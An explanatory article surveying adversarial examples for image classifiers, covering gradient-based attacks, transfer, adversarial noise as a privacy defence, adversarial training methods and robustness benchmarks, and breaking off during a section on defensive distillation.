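# Robust classifiers, large-noise adversarial examples, and adversarial noise as a privacy defence

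## Adversarial examples and the use of noise against inference

An adversarial example is an input with noise crafted to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer, or a specific answer chosen by whoever added the noise. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the effect in networks that recognise images, and most research since has treated it as a security flaw. The noise can also protect privacy. Classifiers can infer facts that people would rather keep private from data they leave in public view, and adding noise that fools the classifier blocks the inference. This protection works only if the noise fools the other party's classifier, and researchers have spent more than a decade building classifiers that are harder to fool.

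### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function C that takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. For a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel. Much of the early work used two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers), and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) in ten classes.

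A neural network passes the input through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions and ends with one raw score per label. These scores are the logits, Z₁, Z₂ and so on. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

Fᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. C(x) is the label with the highest value.

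Training reduces a loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. It uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, and how fast.

The attacker's ideal is the smallest noise d that does the job:

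minimise the size of d, subject to C(x + d) ≠ C(x), with every entry of x + d between 0 and 1.

That is the untargeted version. In the targeted version, the condition becomes C(x + d) = t, where the attacker picks the label t. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted version and solved it approximately, because finding an exact solution is infeasible for a neural network. They found adversarial examples for every image they tried. The direction of the noise matters far more than the amount. On MNIST, crafted noise of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of 1.0 per pixel, about sixteen times larger, left accuracy at 51%.

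### Measuring the noise

In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines adversarial examples as modified samples that are similar to the original but change the model's prediction. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three widely used measures of this similarity. The L0 size is the number of entries that change. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any one entry.

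If the noise changes k entries by the same amount e, its L0 size is k, its L-infinity size is e and its L2 size is e√k. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers often quote noise in those units, and 8/255 is a common figure for CIFAR-10. Changing every entry of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 0.0314 × √3072, or about 1.74. Switching three entries from 0 to 1 gives nearly the same L2 size.

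| Noise | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Three entries go from 0 to 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels of an MNIST image change by 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| 32 MNIST pixels go from 0 to 1 | 32 | 5.66 | 1 |

A statement that a classifier withstands noise "up to 1.7" means little unless the reader knows which measure of size is being used. Carlini and Wagner add that none of the three measures perfectly matches what people perceive as similar.

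### Four ways to craft it

The cheapest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss once and move every entry by the full noise budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this gradient-sign attack made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of test images and a deeper network misclassify 89.4%.

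Their explanation is that such a crude method works because many tiny changes add up in high dimensions. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n entries, with weights of average magnitude m. Noise that changes each entry by ε, matching the sign of its weight, shifts the score by ε·m·n. With ε = 8/255, n = 3,072 and weights of 0.1, the shift is about 9.6. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about 0.17.

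Researchers dispute how well this carries over from linear models to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear around an input and found it false. The original and its gradient-sign counterpart lie in different linear regions, and the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. Yet Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit is mostly linear along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. Both findings can be true because a line can cross many small linear regions while the logit along it stays nearly linear. The arithmetic is probably a good account of why small changes accumulate, but a poor description of the network's fine structure.

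Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the gradient-sign step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the noise budget ε around x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every entry by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
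3. If any entry has strayed more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

On CIFAR-10, they used PGD with a budget of 8 (out of 255) and a step size of 2, taking 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The conjecture remains unproven, and a failed PGD attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

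The saliency-map attack, JSMA, changes a few entries by a large amount, whereas gradient-sign and PGD attacks change every entry slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, compute how each pixel affects the score of every label. For each pair of pixels they take α, the combined effect on the target label's score, and β, the combined effect on all the other scores. Among pairs with α above zero and β below zero, they choose the one with the largest −α·β, set both pixels to full brightness, and repeat the process until the classifier assigns the target label or the limit on changed pixels is reached. They use pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. The attack produced the target label 97% of the time, and successful examples changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. This noise is small by the L0 measure but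 close to the maximum possible by L-infinity.

Carlini and Wagner went back to the smallest-noise problem and solved it better. Their L2 attack minimises

‖d‖² + c · f(x + d), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −k )

The inner part of f is the amount by which the highest-scoring other label leads the target t. Minimising f closes that lead and then reverses it, until the target leads by k. The constant c balances small noise against success, and a search finds the smallest c that works. The attack succeeded on every image. For randomly chosen targets, the noise had an average L2 length of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly, the CIFAR-10 noise would change each entry by about 1.5 brightness steps out of 255.

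The parameter k (κ in the original) sets how confident the classifier must be in the wrong label. At k = 0, the search stops as soon as the target label's logit equals the highest logit among the other labels. At k = 20, the target's logit must lead by 20, which after softmax makes the target about 485 million times as probable as the next most likely label. A larger lead requires more noise, but it is useful because the attacker may not have access to the classifier they want to fool.

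### When the classifier is out of reach

All four attacks use gradients, so the attacker needs access to the classifier itself. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Its definition includes adaptive attacks, which take account of any defence in place. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

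Black-box attacks are practical because of transfer, the tendency of noise that fools one classifier to fool others that do the same task. An attacker can train a substitute, craft noise against it, and send the result to the real target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how often this works on MNIST. A support vector machine and a decision tree misclassified 91% and 87% of the examples crafted against a logistic regression. A neural network was much harder to fool with examples crafted against other kinds of classifier, with error rates between 1% and 38%. They also attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using a substitute trained with only 800 queries, and caused error rates of 96% and 89%.

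Adversarial examples usually need more noise to transfer from one network to another. When Szegedy and colleagues used only the least noise that fooled one small network, the examples fooled a slightly larger one 6.6% of the time. Papernot and colleagues used gradient-sign noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as much, and at least 49% of examples transferred between neural networks. The networks and training sets differed, so the comparison is loose. Carlini and Wagner give a cleaner one. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and raised k, the attack's confidence parameter, which increases the noise. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily and came close to 100% at k = 20. Reaching that rate on a network hardened by defensive distillation, an early defence, took k = 40.

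How well an adversarial example transfers to a new classifier also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), untargeted examples transfer easily, while targeted ones rarely keep their target label on the new classifier. With two labels, the distinction disappears because there is only one wrong answer.

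Adversarial noise transfers much less well to a robust classifier, meaning one built so that fooling it takes more noise. Mądry and colleagues trained such a classifier on CIFAR-10, and it labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. White-box PGD within the budget of 8 cut its accuracy to 45.8%. PGD noise made on a separately trained copy of the same robust network cut it to 64.2%, and noise made on an ordinary network of the same design lowered it only to 86.0%.

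### The protector and the inference attacker

Adversarial examples are usually described as the work of an attacker trying to evade a classifier, such as a spam filter or malware detector. *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jia and Gong, 2019) considers the reverse case, in which the attacker runs the classifier on public data to infer a private attribute, and a protector adds noise to that data before the attacker sees it. *Privacy Protection via Adversarial Examples* (Jia, 2022) notes that people mostly view adversarial examples as an offensive technique, though the same mathematics applies to attack and defence.

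Jia and Gong collect a table of such inferences, several of which involve everyday activities. A classifier can infer a person's age, gender or political views from the pages they like on a social network, as Cambridge Analytica did to Facebook users on a large scale. It can use the pattern of someone's network traffic to infer which website they are visiting, even when the traffic is encrypted. It can also infer who wrote an anonymous text from its style.

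The page-likes case shows how the attack works. Some users publish both their likes and their politics. The attacker collects their profiles, trains a classifier to predict politics from likes, and runs it on users who publish only the likes. This is attribute inference. (NIST uses the same name for a different attack, in which someone infers sensitive attributes of the records in a model's training data.)

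The protector is worse off than an ordinary evasion attacker in three ways. The protector does not know which classifier the inference attacker will use, and so has to craft noise against a substitute and rely on it transferring to the real one. The protector may also be software, such as a browser extension, that does not know the user's true attribute and so cannot tell which answer would be wrong. Finally, the altered data must stay useful, because a user who likes pages wants decent recommendations in return. *AttriGuard*, a 2018 defence by the same two researchers, is meant to address all three difficulties for social-network data.

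The protector also has to act first, by publishing the protected data, whereas a spammer can probe a filter whose owner has already committed to a classifier. The inference attacker can study the published data, learn how the defence works, and choose or retrain a classifier to counter it, and the protector cannot recall what is already public.

An obvious choice for that attacker is a robust classifier. Jia and Gong report that *AttriGuard* still worked against three kinds available at the time, but they expected better ones. They speculate, without trying to prove it, that robust classifiers are "always vulnerable to adversarial examples that have large enough noise". If so, the protector could still defeat the better classifiers by adding more noise, but this would cause more utility loss, that is, more damage to the legitimate use of the data. Whether the claim is true of every classifier,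 and whether it would help the protector if it were, depends a good deal on what "large" means.

### Three meanings of "large"

Noise can be large relative to the perturbation budget for which a classifier was trained or tested. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy falls sharply just above that limit. Because this measure of size depends on the defence, it doesn't indicate how the altered image looks.

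Noise can also be large enough to change what a person sees. Papernot and colleagues showed paid volunteers online digits altered by the saliency-map attack. People read 95% of the unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of the altered ones when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784). Above that threshold, they read 71% correctly. The amount of noise that confuses people depends on the kind of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues note that people easily read MNIST digits under gradient-sign noise of 0.25 per pixel, which has an L2 length of 7. Mądry and colleagues show digits with noise of L2 length 4.5 and remark that "even human could be confused" by them, although their network still classified such images fairly well.

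The last sense, noise large enough to spoil the data's use, is the one that matters to a protector. People don't look at a list of page likes as they do a photograph, so human perception can't be used to judge the size of the noise. The L-infinity size, in which most image researchers state their budgets, doesn't help either, because a like is either 0 or 1 and changing even one is already the largest change that measure allows. Jia and Gong would ideally measure how much worse the recommendations become, but that makes choosing the noise computationally intractable, so they use distances such as the L0 size, the number of likes or ratings that change. The L0 size only roughly reflects the damage to recommendations. Five extra likes could ruin the recommendations for a profile with six likes and barely affect those for a profile with six hundred, yet the L0 size is 5 in both cases.

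## Adversarial training and its noise budget

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by crafting adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. It dates from the first papers on the subject, and Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, still call it the most widely used strategy for robustness. It requires choosing a noise budget ε in advance, which affects both how much noise the network withstands and how well it classifies unaltered inputs.

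### Training against a single step

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but their attack was too slow for extensive experiments. The gradient-sign attack needs only one gradient per image, which made the idea practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network to reduce a weighted sum of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its adversarial counterpart:

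α · L(x, y) + (1 − α) · L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), y)

Here y is the correct label, and they set α to 0.5. Because the weights change throughout training, they keep crafting new examples against the current network.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut the error rate on gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained on images in which every pixel had moved up or down by ε at random still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples, because random changes mostly cancel. The adversarially trained network was overconfident when it failed, giving its wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%.

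For a linear classifier, the single gradient-sign step finds the worst possible noise. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is correct, and no noise within the budget lowers it more than gradient-sign noise.

A deep network is approximately linear only close to the input. Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training worked reasonably well for small ε but failed for large ε, where the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that the attack produces, did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) summarises an explanation by Tramèr and colleagues that the network can end up with gradients that lead to easy examples. The training loss is then low even though harmful noise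 still exists within the budget. This is gradient masking, in which a defence misleads gradient-based attacks but does not remove the adversarial examples.

One-step attacks are just as unreliable for testing. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7, although an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

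### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues started from the guarantee they wanted, which was a low loss under every noise the attacker is allowed to use. If S is the set of allowed noise and θ stands for the network's weights, the training problem is

minimise over θ: E[ maximum over d in S of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

where E is the average over labelled inputs. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. In their experiments S contains all noise with an L-infinity size of at most ε. One-step training is a rough version of the same problem, in which a straight-line approximation replaces the inner search.

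A single training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed. For each image, run PGD within ε to find noise that makes the loss as high as possible.
3. Replace each image with the adversarial example and keep the correct label.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at these new points, and change the weights to lower the loss.

The network changes slightly after each batch, so PGD has to start again for the next one. On MNIST, each PGD search took 40 steps of size 0.01 within a noise budget of 0.3.

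A linear classifier with two inputs shows both halves of adversarial training. Its weights are (2, −1) with no bias, and the input (0.6, 0.4) has the correct label +1. The margin is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. With ε = 0.1, the worst noise is (−0.1, +0.1), which moves the input to (0.5, 0.5) and cuts the margin to 0.5. The outer update then trains on (0.5, 0.5). With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−margin), and a learning rate of 1, the weights become about (2.19, −0.81). The worst noise is still the same, but the margin under it rises from 0.5 to 0.69.

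Changing the weights also changes which noise is worst, so it isn't obvious that step 4 should help. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions, stepping against the gradient at the worst point also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training. The guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests, though, because it would require finding the true maximum and a low loss on images outside the training set.

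The resulting MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 95.6% under the gradient-sign attack, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 random restarts. The gradient-sign attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the robust network's accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

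The size of the network matters too. A network that must give the same answer throughout a box around every image needs a more complicated boundary between classes than one that only has to get the images right. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks with PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size classified accurately after ordinary training. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss.

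The method is also slow. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with ten steps of PGD takes eleven forward and eleven backward passes per batch, compared with one of each for ordinary training.

### TRADES

Min-max training puts all its weight on the adversarial example. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · maximum over d in S of KL( F(x) ‖ F(x + d) ) ]

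The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. This term penalises the network when noise changes its output probabilities, whatever the correct label is. The inner search looks for the noise that changes them most.

A classifier with two labels might give the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the noisy one, so it classifies both correctly. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.23. Multiplying the divergence by β = 6, a common setting for CIFAR-10, gives a penalty of 1.36. Training then adjusts the weights mostly to reduce the difference between the two predictions.

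Raising β can lower both clean and robust accuracy, although it is meant to increase robust accuracy at some loss of clean accuracy. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on a transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.7%. On a smaller conventional network, Teymourian and colleagues found little difference between TRADES and PGD training at 8/255.

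### What happens as the noise grows

One can study the effect of a larger ε by training one network and testing it against increasing noise, or by training a new network for each noise budget.

Mądry and colleagues did the first. Below the training budget, their networks did as well as they did at it, or better. Just above it, the MNIST network's accuracy drops sharply, but the decline on CIFAR-10 is much smoother, as Teymourian and colleagues show with networks trained at 8/255 and attacked with PGD at five other budgets:

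| Training method (at 8/255) | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 70.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |
| TRADES | 69.1% | 61.2% | 45.9% | 32.6% | 20.1% |
| One-step gradient-sign | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In the first two rows, accuracy does not change sharply at the training budget. It is already well below the clean figure of about 79% at 3/255, and a fair number of images are still classified correctly at 16/255. "Robust at 8/255" therefore describes how a network was trained and tested, not the amount of noise needed to fool it, which is less than 8/255 for about half the images.

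The obvious remedy for larger noise is a larger training budget. Teymourian and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks at four budgets, using several cheap methods that take only one gradient step per image. N-FGSM starts that step from a point with extra random noise, and SORA, their own method, adjusts the length of the step as training proceeds. MultiGrad takes three random starting points and changes only the entries on which all three gradients agree in sign. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten steps of PGD:

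| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 87.4% / 66.4% | 79.1% / 48.7% | 69.4% / 37.5% | 61.2% / 29.2% |
| SORA | 87.9% / 66.9% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 27.1% |
| MultiGrad | 87.6% / 66.5% | 80.6% / 48.2% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 74.9% / 0.0% |

(For MultiGrad at 8/255, the table uses the PGD score from the paper's main results. The paper's own comparison of budgets has 43.3% there, which matches the method's score under a different attack.)

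The robust accuracies make sense only if each network was tested at the same noise budget it was trained on. A network trained at 4/255 could hardly score 66% at 8/255 when networks trained at 8/255 score 49% there. The table therefore combines two effects, since the attack gets stronger from left to right and training against a stronger attack lowers clean accuracy. With N-FGSM, quadrupling the budget lowers clean accuracy by 26 points, and the network still misclassifies seven in ten images under attack.

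To isolate what the larger training budget buys, one has to test both networks on the same noise. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, did this with GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack:

| Training method and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% |
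| PGD, 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 19.3% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 10.1% |

With PGD training, doubling the noise budget ε raised accuracy by 11 points at 16/255 but lowered it by 16 points on clean images. With TRADES, doubling the budget made every result worse, including robustness to the noise used in training. Raising ε therefore doesn't reliably make a network more robust to large noise.

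### Catastrophic overfitting

MultiGrad's drop to 0.0% at 16/255, unlike the gradual decline in the other rows, is what researchers call catastrophic overfitting. It occurs mainly in one-step training and reduces accuracy against multi-step attacks to almost zero, often within a single pass through the training data. The failure does not show up in clean accuracy, which for MultiGrad was slightly higher at 16/255 than at 12/255.

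The cause is the same shortcut that appeared in the earliest one-step training, which Teymourian and colleagues describe in more detail. An attack that always takes one step of the same length tests the network only at the end of that step. The network can lower its training loss by classifying those end points correctly while remaining vulnerable between them and the clean image. The loss then rises with distance from the image and falls again near the end of the step, and PGD finds the high-loss region between because it moves in small steps.

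Their one-step network, trained at 8/255, scored 38% under gradient-sign noise at 3/255 and 91% at 5/255. The larger noise made the images easier to classify than clean ones, on which the network scored about 84%. PGD cut its accuracy to below 1% at both budgets. The network had adapted to particular noise lengths, which they call epsilon overfitting.

A model is more likely to learn the shortcut when the noise budget is large, because a longer step passes over more inputs that training never checks. The successful low-compute methods vary the step. N-FGSM does this by adding random noise before the step. SORA compares the gradients before and after the step. If they agree, the loss surface is nearly straight and a long step is safe. Otherwise, SORA lowers the maximum length of the next step. It then draws a random step length, up to that maximum, for each entry of the input.

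How well the faster training methods work depends on the data. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of human tissue, N-FGSM reached 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. SORA reached 35.5%, and full PGD training reached 50.7%. The faster methods have improved a lot, but PGD's slower multi-step search still produces a more robust network.

### Noise of a kind the network did not train on

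A noise budget limits the size of the noise under a particular measure, and training against one measure gives only partial protection against another. An L-infinity budget lets every entry of the image change a little, so the allowed images form a box around the original. Under an L2 budget they form a ball, and one entry can change a lot if the others stay the same. Neither shape contains the other unless it is much larger.

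Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network only on L-infinity noise, yet it coped fairly well with L2 noise of length 4.5. Noise of that length changes each pixel by about 0.16 if it is spread evenly over all 784, which is well within the L-infinity limit used in training. But it can also be concentrated enough to switch 20 pixels from black to white, which is far outside that limit. The test used only PGD, which failed to find concentrated noise that fools the network, but another attack might succeed. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes. Minimising that sum tends to favour large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many.

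Addepalli and colleagues give a fuller comparison on CIFAR-10. Their baseline is a large network trained with AWP, a refinement of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training, so that the result depends less on their exact values. Both this network and the authors' own had trained only on L-infinity noise:

| Noise in the test | AWP | Addepalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 85.3% |
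| L-infinity, 8/255 | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| L2, 0.5 | 60.7% | 64.1% |
| L2, 1 | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| L1, 5 | 37.3% | 45.7% |
| L0, 7 | 39.1% | 44.4% |

Noise that changes every entry by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74 and an L1 size of about 96. L2 noise of length 1 and L1 noise of size 5 are smaller by those measures, yet they do more damage than L-infinity noise of 8/255 because the attacker can put them where the network is most sensitive. Training against L-infinity noise still helps a good deal, since an ordinary network would have almost no robust accuracy on any row of the table. But the noise budget used in training is a poor guide to robustness against noise measured in other ways.

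The set S in the min-max problem can be any set of allowed noise, including the union of an L-infinity box, an L2 ball and an L1 ball. The inner search then runs one attack per measure, and the network trains on whichever result has the highest loss. The inner search already takes a lot of compute, and running several attacks multiplies it. The network must also satisfy all the constraints with the same capacity, and whoever trains it must choose the right measures beforehand. For data such as page likes, a single change already has an L-infinity size of 1, so training against noise of at most 8/255 doesn't expose the network to anything like the noise it will receive.

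### Training for large budgets

A more basic problem with ordinary adversarial training at large budgets is that some of the noise changes what the picture shows. Addepalli and colleagues give the example of a frog that looks partly like a deer at 16/255. Min-max training still labels it "frog", so the network trains on contradictory examples of frogs and deer, and its clean accuracy falls.

Their remedy, oracle-aligned adversarial training, takes its name from an imaginary oracle that gives each altered image the label a person would give it. Ideally the network would resist noise that leaves this label alone and respond to noise that changes it. Asking people about every training image is impractical, so the method crafts two kinds of noise that should behave in the right way:

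1. The training budget starts at a quarter of the maximum and later rises in a straight line. Up to three quarters of the maximum (12/255 when the maximum is 16/255), training proceeds much as in TRADES, because people hardly notice noise of that size.
2. Beyond that point, every other training step uses strong noise that may change the picture. The method crafts noise at a reference budget at least as large as the maximum, and then cuts it back to the current budget for training. The target is a blend of the network's probabilities for the clean image and for the strongly altered one, so the network may move part of the way towards "deer".
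3. The remaining steps use noise that should leave the picture's appearance alone. The attack maximises L(x + d, y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + d), where LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to people. The network must give these examples nearly the same probabilities as the clean image.

The second step relies on the fact that large noise crafted against a robust network tends to resemble the wrong class, while such noise crafted against an ordinary network looks like static. The robust network's classification of a strongly altered image can therefore roughly stand in for a person's.

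On the large CIFAR-10 network, accuracy at 16/255 under AutoAttack rose from 23.1% with AWP to 26.6%, with clean accuracy unchanged at about 85%. The paper gives more weight to a second test, which combines two gradient-free attacks, because their noise is less likely to change what the image shows. Accuracy on that test rose from 30.9% to 35.3%. Accuracy at the ordinary budget of 8/255 also improved, which did not happen with competing methods trained for larger noise.

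These gains are modest. In an experiment on a smaller network, removing both special kinds of training example raised robust accuracy at 16/255 under GAMA from 22.7% to 24.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 80.2% to 77.2%. The special examples therefore mainly preserve clean accuracy that training for large noise would otherwise reduce. Even with them, the best network fails on nearly three quarters of images at 16/255, though some of those failures may be reasonable answers to a changed picture. The training doesn't target 32/255, where noise often changes the label a person would give.

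### Current scores and the cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust networks with AutoAttack at fixed budgets. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected all 186 of its adversarially trained models and compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary classifiers. The most robust model in each of the four categories is a version of MeanSparse, a method from 2024 that improves a network's robustness after training. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000. The last two columns give the shortfall in clean accuracy against the best ordinary model, in percentage points:

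| Category | Leader, clean | Leader, robust | Leader's shortfall | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 5.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 12.2 | 17.9 |

The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, but at least one later result should be considered alongside them. The largest transformer from Wu and colleagues reached 95.8% clean and 75.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is nearly the same as that of the leaderboard's top model, and its clean accuracy is two points higher.

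Much of the recent progress comes from extra training data. Wu and colleagues generated 50 million images and trained with TRADES on a mixture of generated and real ones. In a shorter run with a smaller transformer, a mixture with 90% generated images gave 94.4% clean accuracy and 73.8% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 77.2% and 56.9% for real images alone. Clean and robust accuracy rose together, so part of the apparently unavoidable trade-off between them comes from a shortage of data.

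Smaller reported gains are somewhat suspect because they can depend on the attack used. Gonçalves and colleagues added a small module that rescales a network's internal signals and raised its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 49.1% to 58.7%. Under AutoAttack, the same change raised accuracy only from 44.3% to 47.3%.

The noise budget has hardly changed since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues used the same 8/255 as the main CIFAR-10 category does now. Their network scored 45.8% against a weaker attack. Researchers have since learned to protect many more images at that noise level, but have done much less to extend protection to larger noise. Even the leading model fails on about one image in four at 8/255.

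The comparison with the best ordinary model somewhat overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary model may also have a better design. Where Bunzel could match a robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the average shortfall ranged from 4.0 points for L2 noise on CIFAR-10 to 14.0 on CIFAR-100, and was 7.9 in the main CIFAR-10 category. The matched figures come from different published sources, so small differences between categories mean little.

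Losing a few points of accuracy can still matter a great deal when ordinary classifiers are nearly perfect. The leading robust model in the main category misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, about thirteen times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model. An inference attacker who switched to adversarial training would probably see a similar increase in errors on everyone's data, including that of people who add no noise.

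## Defensive distillation and why it fails at small noise

Adversarial training uses a lot of compute and lowers clean accuracy. Defensive distillation seemed to avoid both problems. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained the same network twice, without crafting any adversarial examples, and reported that this almost completely stopped the saliency-map attack. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner showed that the distilled network still had adversarial examples, not much further from the original images than before, which the attack had failed to find.

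### Training at a high temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A small network learns to copy the output probabilities of a large one, called the teacher. These probabilities, or soft labels, contain more information than the correct answer alone. If the teacher gives a badly written 7 probabilities of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, the small network also learns that the two digits can look alike.

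A trained network usually gives almost all the probability to one label, so distillation flattens the output by dividing the logits by a constant T, the temperature:

Fᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, which turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 10, the same logits give 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

The defensive version keeps both networks the same size:

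1. Train the teacher on the correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the same images and the soft labels, still at the high temperature.
4. Discard the teacher and run the new network at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to make the network less overconfident and so smoother around each image. They showed that, for fixed logits, raising T shrinks the gradients of the output probabilities. Step 4 lowers the temperature again, but they argued that the weights would retain the reduced sensitivity. They presented this as an intuition that needed more analysis. They also noted that a perfectly trained second network would reproduce the teacher, so any benefit depended on imperfect training.

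### The reported protection

They tested the defence with the saliency-map attack. For each network, they took 100 images and tried to turn each into all nine wrong labels, changing at most 112 entries. The attack's success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
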